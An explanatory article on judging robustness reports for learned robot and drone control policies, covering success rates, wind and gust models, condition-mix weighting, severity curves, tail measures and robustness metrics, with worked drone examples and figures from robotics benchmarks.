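# How to read a robustness report: telling a genuine policy improvement from a gain that exists only in easy conditions

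## What does a robustness report contain, and what would count as a genuine improvement?

A control policy is the rule that turns what a machine observes into its next action. In current robotics the rule is usually a neural network, which developers train either by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning) or on recordings of people doing the task. A drone's policy, for example, may take in the vehicle's position, tilt and speed thirty times a second and set the speed of each motor in reply. In a robustness report, developers or an outside tester record how often a policy does its job in ordinary conditions and how often it still does so in worse ones, such as a stronger wind, a heavier load or a camera knocked out of place. People use these reports to choose between policies, and especially to decide whether a new policy is better than the one it would replace.

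Testers count results in episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, scored as a success or failure or by some measure of error. The success rate is the percentage of episodes that succeed. Clean conditions, also called nominal, are the undisturbed or familiar conditions in which developers usually tune a policy. Shifted conditions differ from clean ones in a way the tester states. If the tester writes only that the drone flew "in wind", the reader learns almost nothing about the shift.

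### The parts of a report

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that papers on robot learning commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. A usable report has to define success and give the conditions, the number of episodes in each, the scores, an interval around each score, a baseline for comparison and the number of training seeds.

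Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, provides all of them and is a good example. Huang trained policies in five kinds of simulated wind, from still air to a large-eddy simulation (a computation of the airflow that resolves its larger eddies), and then flew every policy in all five. The stated conditions cover the aircraft (a 0.83 kg racing quadrotor), the task (hovering one metre above the ground) and the mean wind speed (0, 4, 8 or 12 m/s). Huang ran 50 episodes for each pairing of a training wind with a test wind, ten with each of five policies.

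Those five policies differ only in their training seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. The same method with a different seed produces a different network, sometimes a noticeably better or worse one. A result from one seed is therefore evidence about one network, and may be weak evidence about the method.

A score needs a rule for success. Huang set one before the tests and applied it to every controller: an episode ends in a crash if the drone touches the ground, tilts past 60° or leaves its permitted space. In *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) have quadcopters follow a path and count a flight as failed if the vehicle is ever more than 5 m from where it should be. A drone that strays 4 m still succeeds by this rule, which is acceptable over an open field but not beside a wall. Many reports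 therefore add a continuous measure, such as average position error, to the success rate. Partial progress can be informative too. One of the pancake-flipping policies that Kress-Gazit's group tested succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Its failures almost always came at the next step, moving the pancake from the griddle to a plate.

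An interval gives the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed one. Huang uses the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of episodes. For a crash rate of 10% in 50 flights, this is about 4 percentage points, so a policy whose true rate is 6% or 14% could easily have produced the same count. Even a careful report can contain a conclusion that its data don't support. Huang concludes that the policies trained on simple gusts have the lowest crash rate in every test wind, but in three of the five winds they crashed in 2% of flights, while policies trained on a more elaborate wind with vortices did not crash at all. The difference is one flight in fifty, which is too small to support any ranking, including the one a reader would take from the summary.

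The baseline is whatever the new policy has to beat, so the size of a gain depends on how good the baseline is. Huang compares the learned policies with two classical controllers that need no training. A company would more likely compare a new policy with the one already on its drones.

### Kinds of shift

A policy can cope with one kind of shift and collapse under another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by the part of the interaction between policy and world that changes. They write a single step of control as a product of probabilities:

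p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, o is what the policy observes of it, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward, which the policy is trained to maximize. A shift changes at least one of these factors, while the policy's learned parameters may stay the same.

A change in p(s) is a shift in the starting state, as when a drone begins its flight already tilted. A change in p(o | s) is a shift in observation, as when someone moves the camera but the scene stays the same. A change in p(s′ | s, a) is a shift in dynamics, meaning that the same action has a different effect. Zhang and colleagues produce one such shift by attaching or dropping an off-centre payload at a random moment in flight, and another by weakening individual rotors. A change in the reward is a shift in the task, for example from holding a position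 to saving battery. The remaining term, p(a | s, o), can change when engineers lower the numerical precision of the same network to fit it onto a small onboard chip.

Which of two methods is more robust can depend on the shift being tested. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of simulated robot-hand tasks in which the policies worked from camera images. Two training methods, PIE-G and SGQN, had similar success rates in the original scene, roughly 86% and 89% (estimates taken from published training curves). Under a severe change of colours, PIE-G kept 60% and SGQN only 32%. Under a severe change of camera view, the order reversed, with 16% for PIE-G and 51% for SGQN. Wibowo and colleagues therefore want claims of robustness limited to the shifts tested, so a test in gusts would support only a claim about gusts.

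Shifts can also be unplanned. Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran a shirt-folding policy after their laboratory was reorganised, with the shirt in the same starting positions as before. Its success rate fell from 13 of 20 attempts to 0 of 8.

### What makes a test "gust-heavy"

Wind acts on a drone through drag, so a gust is a shift in dynamics, and the same motor speeds take the drone somewhere else. The usual description of a windy condition gives the mean wind speed and the turbulence intensity, which is the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean. The Glossary of Meteorology's *turbulence intensity* entry uses the same ratio to characterise the intensity of gusts in an airflow. At a mean of 8 m/s and an intensity of 20%, the standard deviation is 1.6 m/s. If wind speeds follow a normal distribution, as the standard models assume, the wind stays between 6.4 and 9.6 m/s about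 two-thirds of the time and exceeds 11.2 m/s about 2% of the time.

A report has to give both the turbulence intensity and the mean wind speed, because a lower intensity can mean larger fluctuations when the wind is faster. An intensity of 10% in a 12 m/s wind is a standard deviation of 1.2 m/s, while 20% in a 4 m/s wind is 0.8 m/s. The averaging time also matters. DTU Wind Energy's *Turbulence intensity* defines the measure over a period of typically 10 or 60 minutes, but a drone episode may last ten seconds, so two flights at the same nominal intensity can go through quite different wind conditions.

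Engineers also test with single gusts of a fixed shape. The standard shape is the 1-cosine gust:

w(s) = (w_m / 2) · (1 − cos(2πs / d_m)), for s between 0 and d_m

where s is the distance into the gust, w_m its peak speed and d_m its full length. Take a gust with a peak of 6 m/s and a length of 20 m. At its edge the cosine is 1 and the gust speed is zero. Five metres in, the cosine is 0 and the speed is 3 m/s. At ten metres the cosine is −1 and the speed reaches 6 m/s, after which it falls back through 3 m/s at fifteen metres to zero at twenty. If a steady wind of 8 m/s carries this gust past a hovering drone, the total wind climbs from 8 to 14 m/s in 1.25 seconds and is back at 8 after 2.5. A policy that acts thirty times a second has about 37 actions before the peak. Shorten the gust to 5 m and it has nine. The peak speed is unchanged, but the test has become much harder on slow reactions.

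A report needs to state the length of its gusts and define "length", because sources measure it differently. Huang uses d_m for the whole gust, while Leahy (2008), in *Discrete Gust Model for Launch Vehicle Assessments*, uses the same symbol for half of it, the distance to the peak. The US airworthiness rule for large aeroplanes, eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, also uses the distance to the peak. It requires designers to try enough distances between 30 and 350 feet (about 9 to 107 m) to find the one that strains each part of the structure most, because every vehicle responds more to some gust lengths than to others. Huang puts the critical range for a quadrotor at about one to ten rotor diameters. For a drone with 5-inch propellers, that is 0.13 to 1.3 m, but the gusts in Huang's tests ran from 5 to 50 m, so the tests may have missed the lengths that would have affected the drone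 most.

A 1-cosine gust is a discrete gust, meaning a single, exactly repeatable event whose size and shape the tester chooses. Continuous turbulence is a random process with no beginning or end, in which fluctuations of many sizes overlap. Simulators usually generate it from the Dryden or the von Kármán model, two standard formulas for how wind energy is distributed across wavelengths. Each random seed produces a different stretch of wind. The airworthiness rule treats discrete gusts and continuous turbulence as separate criteria, and an aeroplane has to meet both. The terms are used more loosely in drone reports. Zhang and colleagues use "gusty wind" to mean Dryden turbulence, whereas Huang's "discrete gusts" are 1-cosine events. Success in one kind of wind is weak evidence of success in the other.

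Leahy gives a way to relate them. Suppose the gust speed is zero at some point. At a distance d further along the wind, it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the turbulence, ρ = e^(−d/L), and L is the length scale over which the fluctuations stay correlated. In Leahy's worked case, severe turbulence at an altitude of 10 km, σ is 7.72 m/s, L is 1,230 m and the distance to the peak is 500 m. The gust with a 1% chance of being exceeded then peaks at 14.83 m/s. For the drone's wind, with σ at 1.6 m/s, the peak 10 m in, and L at 10 m as in Huang's simulations, the same calculation gives a 1% gust of about 3.8 m/s. The 6 m/s gust above is about four standard deviations from zero, so it would be very rare in that turbulence. A tester may have good reasons to include it, since rare gusts are the ones that break drones, but the report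 should then make clear that the tester chose the gust rather than drawing it from the turbulence model.

The effect of a gust also depends on the drone. Huang repeated the tests on a 27-gram drone. In turbulence with a mean wind of 8 m/s, the learned policies crashed the small drone in 36 to 58% of flights and the racing drone in 0 to 8%. Huang estimates that the wind accelerates the small drone at about 8 m/s², close to the acceleration of gravity, and the racing drone at only 0.5 m/s².

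### Two new policies with the same score

In this invented example, a company flies its drones with an old policy, O, and has two candidates to replace it, A and B. Each policy flies 1,000 test episodes: 700 in calm air, 200 in moderate wind and 100 in gust-heavy wind. Gust-heavy wind here has a mean speed of 8 m/s and a turbulence intensity of 20%, with discrete gusts added. The numbers of successful episodes are as follows.

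| Policy | Calm (700 episodes) | Moderate (200) | Gust-heavy (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O (old) | 630 (90.0%) | 160 (80.0%) | 42 (42.0%) | 832 (83.2%) |
| A (new) | 679 (97.0%) | 160 (80.0%) | 41 (41.0%) | 880 (88.0%) |
| B (new) | 644 (92.0%) | 168 (84.0%) | 68 (68.0%) | 880 (88.0%) |

Both candidates add 48 successes to O's total, a gain of 4.8 percentage points, but they do so in different conditions. A report that gave only the last column would hide this difference. A has 49 more successes than O in calm air, the same number in moderate wind and one fewer in gusts. B has 14 more in calm air, 8 more in moderate wind and 26 more in gusts, so over half of its gain comes from gusts, which make up a tenth of the flights.

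### What a higher score can mean

A rise from 83.2% to 88.0% may be a robustness gain, which is an improvement under shifted conditions beyond what we would expect from better performance in clean conditions. The definition subtracts this expected improvement because a policy that flies better in general will usually fly somewhat better in wind too. Effective robustness quantifies the expectation using a line fitted to earlier policies. B is the policy that may have made a robustness gain. Its success rate rose by 2 points in calm air and by 26 in gusts, and the small improvement in calm air is unlikely to explain the large one in gusts.

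The rise may also be real but confined to clean conditions, as A's appears to be. A fails 21 times in 700 calm-air flights, 70% fewer than the old policy's 70 failures, while B fails 56 times. An operator who surveys fields on still mornings should prefer A to B and would be right to pay for it. But it would be a mistake to call A's gain robustness. A clean-condition artifact is a rise in the headline score that comes from easy conditions and is mistaken for a gain in robustness. The word "artifact" refers to that mistaken inference, since the 49 extra successful flights are real. An operator on a windy coast who bought A because of its 88% score would see it fail in 59 of every 100 gust-heavy flights, compared with 58 for the old policy and 32 for B.

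The score may also have risen without the policy getting better at anything, through chance, an easier draw of test conditions or a change in the scoring. If a tester allowed O to stray 2 m from its position and then allowed its successor 5 m, the success rate would go up with no change in how the drone flies. Differences in judgement between scorers can also raise the score. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and put the cup down on the table so that it tipped over. Two counted a failure and the third a success. If those two had scored one policy and the third had scored its rival, the rival would have had the better record for identical behaviour.

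Both readings can be true at once. Some of B's 26 extra successes could come from better control in gusts, and others from milder wind on the day of its test. The table contains only counts, which would be the same in either case.

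## How can two policies with the same average differ so much in gusts?

An average success rate is the sum of each condition's success rate multiplied by its share of the episodes. In the drone example, policy A averages 0.70 × 97% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.10 × 41% = 88.0%, and policy B averages 0.70 × 92% + 0.20 × 84% + 0.10 × 68% = 88.0%. Calm air has seven times the weight of gust-heavy wind, so A's 5-point lead in calm air adds 3.5 points to its average, while B's 27-point lead in gusts adds only 2.7. B's 4-point lead in moderate wind adds the remaining 0.8.

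Subtracting one sum from the other gives the difference for any mix of conditions:

B − A = −0.05 · calm + 0.04 · moderate + 0.27 · gust

Here calm, moderate and gust are the shares of episodes in each condition, and they add up to 1. The policies tie at 88% only because the tester chose shares of 70, 20 and 10%. With other shares, the same per-condition results can put one policy ahead.

| Calm / moderate / gust-heavy | O | A | B | B − A (points) |
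|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 12 / 3 | 87.4% | 93.3% | 90.3% | −3.0 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 83.2% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0.0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 77.4% | 80.7% | 84.8% | +4.1 |

If moderate wind stays at 20% of episodes, each percentage point of episodes that moves from calm air to gusts shifts the comparison by 0.32 points in B's favour, and the two policies tie when gusts make up 10%. This break-even share falls as moderate wind becomes more common, because B also does better in moderate wind. It is about 16% with no moderate wind, and once moderate wind exceeds 56% of episodes, B leads even without gusts.

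Published benchmark scores also depend on the mix of test conditions. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, and added 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. Every kind has equal weight in the overall score. Ten of the 22 affect the camera images and only three affect the robot's sense of its own joints and position, so vision supplies 45% of the score. One policy, TBD-VLA, beats another, CogACT, by 59.5% to 58.3% overall. If the five groups of disturbance were weighted equally, the lead would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.3. A user with good cameras and unreliable joint sensors should probably prefer CogACT, which scores 56.8% when joint and position sensing is disturbed, compared with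 49.7% for TBD-VLA.

Averages over tasks can hide just as much. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 85.52% and 85.50% over 50 tasks for two versions of a robot policy built on different vision-language networks. On the bell-pressing task, one succeeds in 57% of undisturbed attempts and the other in 15%.

### Using the wind the drone will meet

The remedy is to keep the success rate for each condition but weight it by how often that condition is expected in use, instead of by its share of the test. The operator can get these weights from a weather record for the site by sorting the hours in which the drones would fly into the test's three classes. If 1,000 such hours contain 600 calm, 300 moderate and 100 gust-heavy ones, A's expected success rate is 86.3% and B's is 87.2%.

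The wind classes in the weather record have to match those in the test. In the example, gust-heavy wind has a mean speed of 8 m/s, so the success rate measured there is a poor guide to a day with a mean of 14 m/s. The gust share also depends on the operator's rules. If a company reliably cancels flights in gusts, its gust share is zero, and A leads by 3 points when calm and moderate wind keep their original proportion. Reweighting also magnifies errors in the gust result, which comes from only 100 episodes.

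Often nobody knows the mix, for example when a manufacturer sells drones to customers in many places, but some choices don't depend on it. B has a higher success rate than O in all three conditions, so it has the higher average under every possible mix. A is better than O unless gust-heavy flights are more than seven times as common as calm ones, which is hard to imagine for a commercial operator. If moderate wind makes up near 20% of flights and all failures are equally bad, an operator who can't say whether gusts make up 2% or 6% of flights can still choose A over B, because both figures are below the break-even share of 10%. If the plausible range includes the break-even point, the report should give the separate rates and leave the choice to the buyer.

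### Success against the strength of the disturbance

Sorting wind into three classes is still coarse. A severity curve gives more detail by plotting success against the strength of the disturbance, such as mean wind speed or the peak of a gust. Each policy has its own curve, which shows where success begins to fall and how steeply.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks unchanged and altered only the robot's setup, for example by twisting a camera mount or making the arm respond too strongly to commands. It tested 11 kinds of change at five levels each. Average success across eight policies was 93.2% in the normal setup and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels one to five. Testing only at the first level would have suggested that these policies hardly depend on the setup, but at the fifth they failed about half the time.

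A common way to summarise a curve is the strength at which success falls to 50%, which Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, calls the failure boundary. Finding it requires interpolating between tested strengths. Under motion blur in LIBERO-MOR, the policy π0.5 succeeds in 65% of episodes when the blur spreads over 5 pixels, 34.5% at 9 pixels and 0.5% at 15. Success drops 30.5 points between 5 and 9 pixels, and reaching 50% takes 15 of those points, so the curve crosses 50% about halfway between the two, at roughly 7 pixels. Another policy, GR00T-N1.7, scores 63%, 63.5% and 53% at the same strengths. Its 50% point lies beyond 15 pixels, and a report should say that rather than extrapolate a figure.

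The 50% point can also move when a second condition changes. In Kim's fitted formula for a robot arm that grips and moves objects, the friction needed for 50% success rises with the object's mass. A 0.5 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. The formula is only moderately accurate. It ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success 78% of the time. The equivalent for a drone would be a 50% wind speed that falls as the payload grows, so a "maximum wind" figure is incomplete without the payload.

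A 50% failure rate is far too high for most operators. They may care more about the wind speed at which success drops below 95%, and the policy that stays above 50% in stronger wind can be the first to drop below 95%. In the drone example, B stays above 50% in gust-heavy wind, while A falls below 50% somewhere between moderate and gust-heavy wind. But A succeeds on 97% of flights in calm air, and B never reaches 95% in any tested condition.

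A test at one strength can favour either policy because A's and B's curves cross between calm air and moderate wind. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found the same pattern in image classifiers when an attacker makes tiny changes to images to cause mistakes. Of four training methods meant to resist such attacks, adversarial training had the lowest error, 38%, when the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. It was third at four levels and last at eight, with an error of 92%. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two separate sets of strengths, it is possible to construct two classifiers so that one wins throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Testing some strengths therefore can't guarantee the ranking at others, although a smooth curve with closely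 spaced points makes a surprise less likely. They checked 22 conference papers on the subject and found that 12 gave results for a single strength.

Some improvements raise the whole curve by a similar amount. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) compares a base policy with a version that compensates for errors in the arm's movements. When the fault comes from heat, the gap between the two policies stays roughly constant as the fault gets worse, but with a heavy payload or worn joints, it widens. A widening gap is better evidence that the new policy copes with the disturbance, because a policy that is simply better at the task could produce a constant one.

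### Where the test cannot separate policies

Every policy may succeed at the mild end of a severity curve and fail at the severe end, so two policies with the same score at either end may still differ greatly in between. Kim ran 10,000 of 30,000 simulated attempts in the region where the success rate had earlier been between 30% and 70%, because attempts in very easy or very hard conditions add little information about the boundary.

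LIBERO-MOR has a clear case of a floor. When the tester adds one irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 0.5% of episodes and AVA-VLA in 1.5%. With three irrelevant clauses, the rates are 0% and 1%. The curves are almost flat only because success is already close to zero with one clause. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) likewise attributes some small losses, and even small gains, to a success rate that was already low before the disturbance.

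A floor can also mean that the task has become impossible. Cui and colleagues checked for this by replaying human demonstrations with commands corrected for the fault. When they rotated the directions of the arm's movements by up to 25 degrees, the corrected replays succeeded about as often as replays in the normal setup. The task was still solvable, so the failures there came from the policies. The corresponding check in wind is whether the motors have enough thrust to resist the gusts. Huang recorded this for the racing drone and found that no learned policy reached the motors' limit in any of 6,750 episodes with mean winds of up to 12 m/s.

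Huang's curves also show a ceiling effect, because the winds separate one controller from the rest but are too weak to show where the others fail. In turbulence with an intensity of 10%, a conventional PID controller, which corrects for the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, already crashes in more than half of flights at a mean wind of 2 m/s. The learned policies never crash in more than 14% of flights at any speed, and a second conventional controller never crashes.

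As a disturbance shrinks towards nothing, success should approach the clean score. In LIBERO-RIG it does, with a loss of 1.8 points at the mildest level. In LIBERO-MOR, however, π0.5's success rate falls from 97% in clean episodes to 74.5% with light JPEG compression (quality 90) and to about 74% with the slightest changes in brightness or image noise. These losses are similar even though the disturbances are slight and different, so something else may differ between the clean and disturbed runs. Running the test with the disturbance switched on but its strength set to zero would show whether it does. Cui and colleagues had a natural control of this kind in NORA, a policy that doesn't use the robot's wrist camera. Moving that camera should have changed nothing, yet 30 of 2,000 episodes ended differently. The net effect was only four successes, far too small to matter for the main results.

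### When success rises with the disturbance

In LIBERO-MOR, some policies succeed more often as more irrelevant objects are added to the scene. π0.5 succeeds in 75.5% of episodes with one added object, 82% with three, and 93% with five. GR00T-N1.7, TBD-VLA and CogACT also improve at both steps.

Many other reversals in the benchmark are small enough to be noise. Each score comes from 200 episodes, so one changed outcome moves it by half a percentage point. π0.5's rise from 74% to 75% under a stronger change in brightness is a difference of only two episodes. The rise from 75.5% to 93% is a difference of 35 episodes, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a disturbance may interact with particular tasks, accidentally help the robot somewhere along its path, or lead it into situations it would not otherwise meet.

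The levels may also be in the wrong order. Each level is the number of added objects, and five objects don't necessarily make the task harder than one. Cui and colleagues avoided this mistake when they changed how often the robot receives commands. Their five levels were 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 times a second, where training had used 20, and they tell readers to interpret the results by rate, not level number. They excluded this test when they checked whether success falls with severity. In the remaining 304 combinations of policy, task set and kind of change, only 17 showed no downward trend in success, and in those the harshest level beat the mildest by at most 1.2 points. A rise of 17.5 points is therefore unusual, and a problem with the test is the first explanation to check. The next step would be to look at the episodes that failed with one added object and succeeded with five.

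Wind strength has several components, so a strong but steady wind may be easier to fly in than a weaker one with short gusts. If a tester orders conditions only by mean speed, there could be a real rise in success at higher speeds even though turbulence makes flying harder for every policy. Huang's highest crash rate for a learned policy was 14%, at 4 m/s; the highest at 12 m/s was 12%. That gap is too small to interpret, but a larger one would be a reason to plot success against gust length or fluctuation size as well as mean speed.

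### Summaries that keep the hard cases visible

Readers often want one number, and several summaries give hard cases more weight than the plain average does. The simplest is the success rate in the worst condition, which for the drone policies is 42% for O, 41% for A and 68% for B. A and B have the same plain average but differ by 27 percentage points on this measure.

Ranking policies by their worst condition instead of their average can reverse the order in published results too. π0.5 has the highest average under disturbance of the seven policies in LIBERO-MOR, 62.7%, compared with 57.4% for GR00T-N1.7. But π0.5 never succeeds under the strongest defocus blur, while GR00T-N1.7 still succeeds in 16.5% of episodes in its own worst condition, severe errors in the reported position of the hand. Which policy is better depends on whether the camera will ever be that far out of focus. A worst-case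 score also depends heavily on which conditions the tester included, since one impossible condition gives every policy a zero. Adding conditions can lower the score but never raise it, so worst cases from tests of different breadth aren't comparable.

Another summary is the mean over the worst 10% of episodes, known in finance as expected shortfall. It needs a graded outcome. A and B both fail in 12% of their 1,000 episodes, so if success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, the worst 100 episodes are all failures and the mean is zero for both policies. If the outcome were position error in metres, the mean would distinguish a drone that drifts slightly too far from one that flies away.

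*SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots, produces such graded outcomes by measuring how far each attempt ends from the threshold for success. In a task with two mugs, one policy succeeded in all 50 attempts and another, π0.5, in 45, with all five failures within 4 mm of the threshold. A slightly looser threshold would have made the two policies equal, but the success rates alone don't show this.

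Position errors in strong wind show why a report needs a separate figure for the worst cases. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) compares a learned controller with a simple conventional one at mean winds of 13 to 15 m/s. At a turbulence intensity of 10%, the conventional controller's mean error is 4.40 m and its median is 2.18 m. The mean is higher because the controller lost the vehicle altogether in a few flights. In five of 90 test conditions the conventional controller strayed more than 15 m, while the learned one never strayed more than 4 m. Those five barely affect the median, and the mean combines them with ordinary flights. An average over the worst 10%, or nine conditions, would mostly reflect the five large errors.

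A third approach is to report the spread of outcomes. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. A second robot always cooks a decent breakfast, and its average score is the same. Most people would want the second robot. Flageat and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty for spread from the average:

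score = average − α · spread

The user chooses α, which sets how much average performance to give up for consistency. When α is zero, the score is the plain average. The recommended measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the outcomes' distances from the median outcome.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot starts each episode from a slightly different position. A method called SAC has an average return of 7,269 with a spread of 1.70, while another, called ES, has an average of 5,306 with a spread of 0.31. When α is 2,000, ES scores higher, 4,627 to 3,646, but only because α is so large. A spread of 1.70 is tiny compared with a return of 7,269, and few users would give up a quarter of the performance to reduce it.

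The median absolute deviation has a more serious weakness for anyone worried about crashes, because it can ignore rare failures. If every superb breakfast has exactly the same score, 85% of the egg-burning robot's outcomes equal the median, so its median absolute deviation is zero however bad the other 15% are. Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because a few extreme outcomes hardly affect it, but a robustness report often needs to show those outcomes. The standard deviation does reflect them, but when outcomes are only success or failure, it adds nothing to the success rate p because it equals √(p(1 − p)). A and B both have p = 0.88, so both have a standard deviation of 0.325.

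The spread between conditions is more informative here than the average. A's success differs by 56 points between calm air and gusts, O's by 48 and B's by 24. But a small spread doesn't by itself make a policy good, since a policy that fails in every condition has a spread of zero.

### What a failure costs

The plain average gives the expected share of successful flights if the mix of conditions is right and all failures are equally serious. In that case, an operator who chooses by the worst condition instead will have more failures. At the mix of 85% calm, 12% moderate and 3% gust-heavy, choosing B for its 68% in gusts means about 30 extra failures per 1,000 flights.

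Failures in gusts may cost much more, though. In calm air a failed flight might end with a safe landing and a second attempt. In gusts the drone may hit something. Suppose a failure costs $200 in calm or moderate wind and $2,000 in gusts. The expected cost is the sum over conditions of flights × failure rate × cost per failure. For 1,000 flights at the 85/12/3 mix:

| Policy | Failures in calm and moderate wind | Failures in gusts | Expected cost |
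|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5 | 17.7 | $45,300 |
| B | 87.2 | 9.6 | $36,640 |

B fails more often but costs $8,660 less, because it has 8.1 fewer failures in gusts, which are expensive, and 37.7 more outside gusts, which are cheap. B costs less overall whenever a failure in gusts costs more than about 4.7 times as much as any other failure.

This calculation is still an average, but of costs instead of successes. If the operator knows the mix of conditions and the costs, it is better than a worst-condition score or a tail mean, which both give weight to bad outcomes without accounting for how likely or how expensive they are. Tail measures are useful when those figures are missing, or when many good outcomes can't offset one bad one. A company with 500 drones can treat a crash as a routine expense, but a company with only one may not survive it. If the drone flies above people, a crash may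 also cause an injury that no number of successful flights makes up for.

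## Which number measures robustness?

An operator can choose between policies A and B by expected cost without deciding which is more robust, but a developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved flight in gusts needs a measure of robustness. Four are common. Shifted success is the success rate in the disturbed condition. The drop is clean success minus shifted success, in percentage points. The share kept is shifted success divided by clean success. Effective robustness is shifted success minus the value predicted from clean success, using a line fitted to earlier policies.

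With calm air as the clean condition and gust-heavy wind as the shifted one, the drone policies score as follows.

| Policy | Shifted success | Drop | Share kept | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 42% | 48 points | 47% | −0.5 points |
| A | 41% | 56 points | 42% | −32 points |
| B | 68% | 24 points | 74% | +19 points |

All four measures put B first and A last, but only because the example is an easy one. In published results they often disagree.

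### Shifted success, drop and share kept

Shifted success is the right measure for someone who will use the policy only in the shifted conditions. But it rises with any improvement, including one unrelated to the disturbance. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two image classifiers. The first is right on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, and the second on 90% and 76%. The second has higher shifted accuracy, but its lead shrinks from ten points on ordinary images to one on shifted images, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

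The drop corrects for that head start, but it favors policies with low success rates to begin with. In *When Absolute State Fails* (2026), one version of a robot arm policy succeeded in 50% of familiar cases and 25% of unfamiliar ones. Another version, which received no reading of the arm's own position, succeeded in 20% of both. Its drop is zero and its share kept is 100%, yet it succeeded less often in the unfamiliar cases. The test was small, with 36 attempts for the second version, so 25% against 20% doesn't prove that the first is better in unfamiliar cases. Still, a zero drop is no reason to prefer a policy that succeeds only 20% of the time.

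The share kept shows how much of its normal success a policy keeps under harder conditions, but not how high its normal success rate is. *HLO-AMP* (2026) reports it for a robot that fetches a box and carries it to a goal. With pushes three times as strong as in training, the robot keeps 98% of its normal success. With box dimensions changed by 30%, it keeps only 65 to 75%. Its normal success rate is 80.7% in 20-second episodes, so its success rate under the stronger pushes is about 79%. In 40-second episodes the normal rate is 87.9%, so a share kept is hard to interpret without the episode length.

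The ratio is also misleading when a policy can succeed by chance. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes a similar measure for medical image models because the baseline includes chance-level performance, which no model can lose. Suppose a robot sorts parts into two bins and gets 90% right in normal light and 70% in dim light. It keeps 78% of its original score. But guessing would get 50% right, so the robot's margin above chance fell by half, from 40 points to 20. For hovering or grasping, the chance level is usually close to zero, so subtracting it hardly changes the ratio.

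### The LIBERO-MAX results

*LIBERO-MAX*, a simulated test of robot arms on household tasks, shows how far these measures can differ. It has 8,000 cases, and each of fourteen policies attempted every case twice. In the base run, the tester changes nothing during the attempt. In the event run, the simulator restores the same starting state and replays the actions of the base run until the gripper first comes close to a designated object. Then one of eight things happens: the target moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, noise corrupts the images, the lighting changes, the colours change, irrelevant objects appear, or an obstacle appears in the approach area. The policy then takes over from the replay. Since both runs are identical up to the event, an earlier mistake can't explain a difference in outcome.

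Each pair of runs has four possible outcomes, which the table counts for four of the policies.

| Policy | Both succeed | Only base succeeds | Only event run succeeds | Both fail | Base success | Success with event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 5,091 | 1,336 | 264 | 1,309 | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| π0.5 | 4,998 | 1,376 | 261 | 1,365 | 79.7% | 65.7% |
| DM0.5 | 4,757 | 1,629 | 210 | 1,404 | 79.8% | 62.1% |
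| SmolVLA | 916 | 1,170 | 287 | 5,627 | 26.1% | 15.0% |

The drops across the fourteen policies range from 11.0 to 25.7 points. SmolVLA has the smallest drop, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of base runs, and the event turned 1,170 of those 2,086 successes (56.1%) into failures, the largest proportion of any policy. MolmoAct2 has a larger drop, 13.4 points, but lost only 20.8% of its base successes, the smallest proportion. SmolVLA is therefore the most robust policy by drop and the least robust by the proportion of base successes lost.

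Two features of the test make SmolVLA's drop look smaller than it should. In about 12% of its cases, the arm never got close enough to the object to trigger the event, so those cases could add nothing to the drop. The base runs also already include scene changes, such as a different camera viewpoint or object texture, because LIBERO-MAX takes its cases from two earlier benchmarks that vary the scene. On standard LIBERO tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 85% of 200 episodes, so most of its loss had probably occurred before any event. Measured from 85%, its drop would be about 70 points, although the two rates come from different sets of episodes.

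π0.5 and DM0.5 are easier to compare. Their base success rates are 79.7% and 79.8%, a difference of 12 cases in 8,000, but after the event they separate to 65.7% and 62.1%. Neither had a head start, so π0.5 comes out ahead whether one looks at shifted success, drop or share kept. When a report contains two policies with nearly equal clean success, comparing them directly avoids most of the argument about measures.

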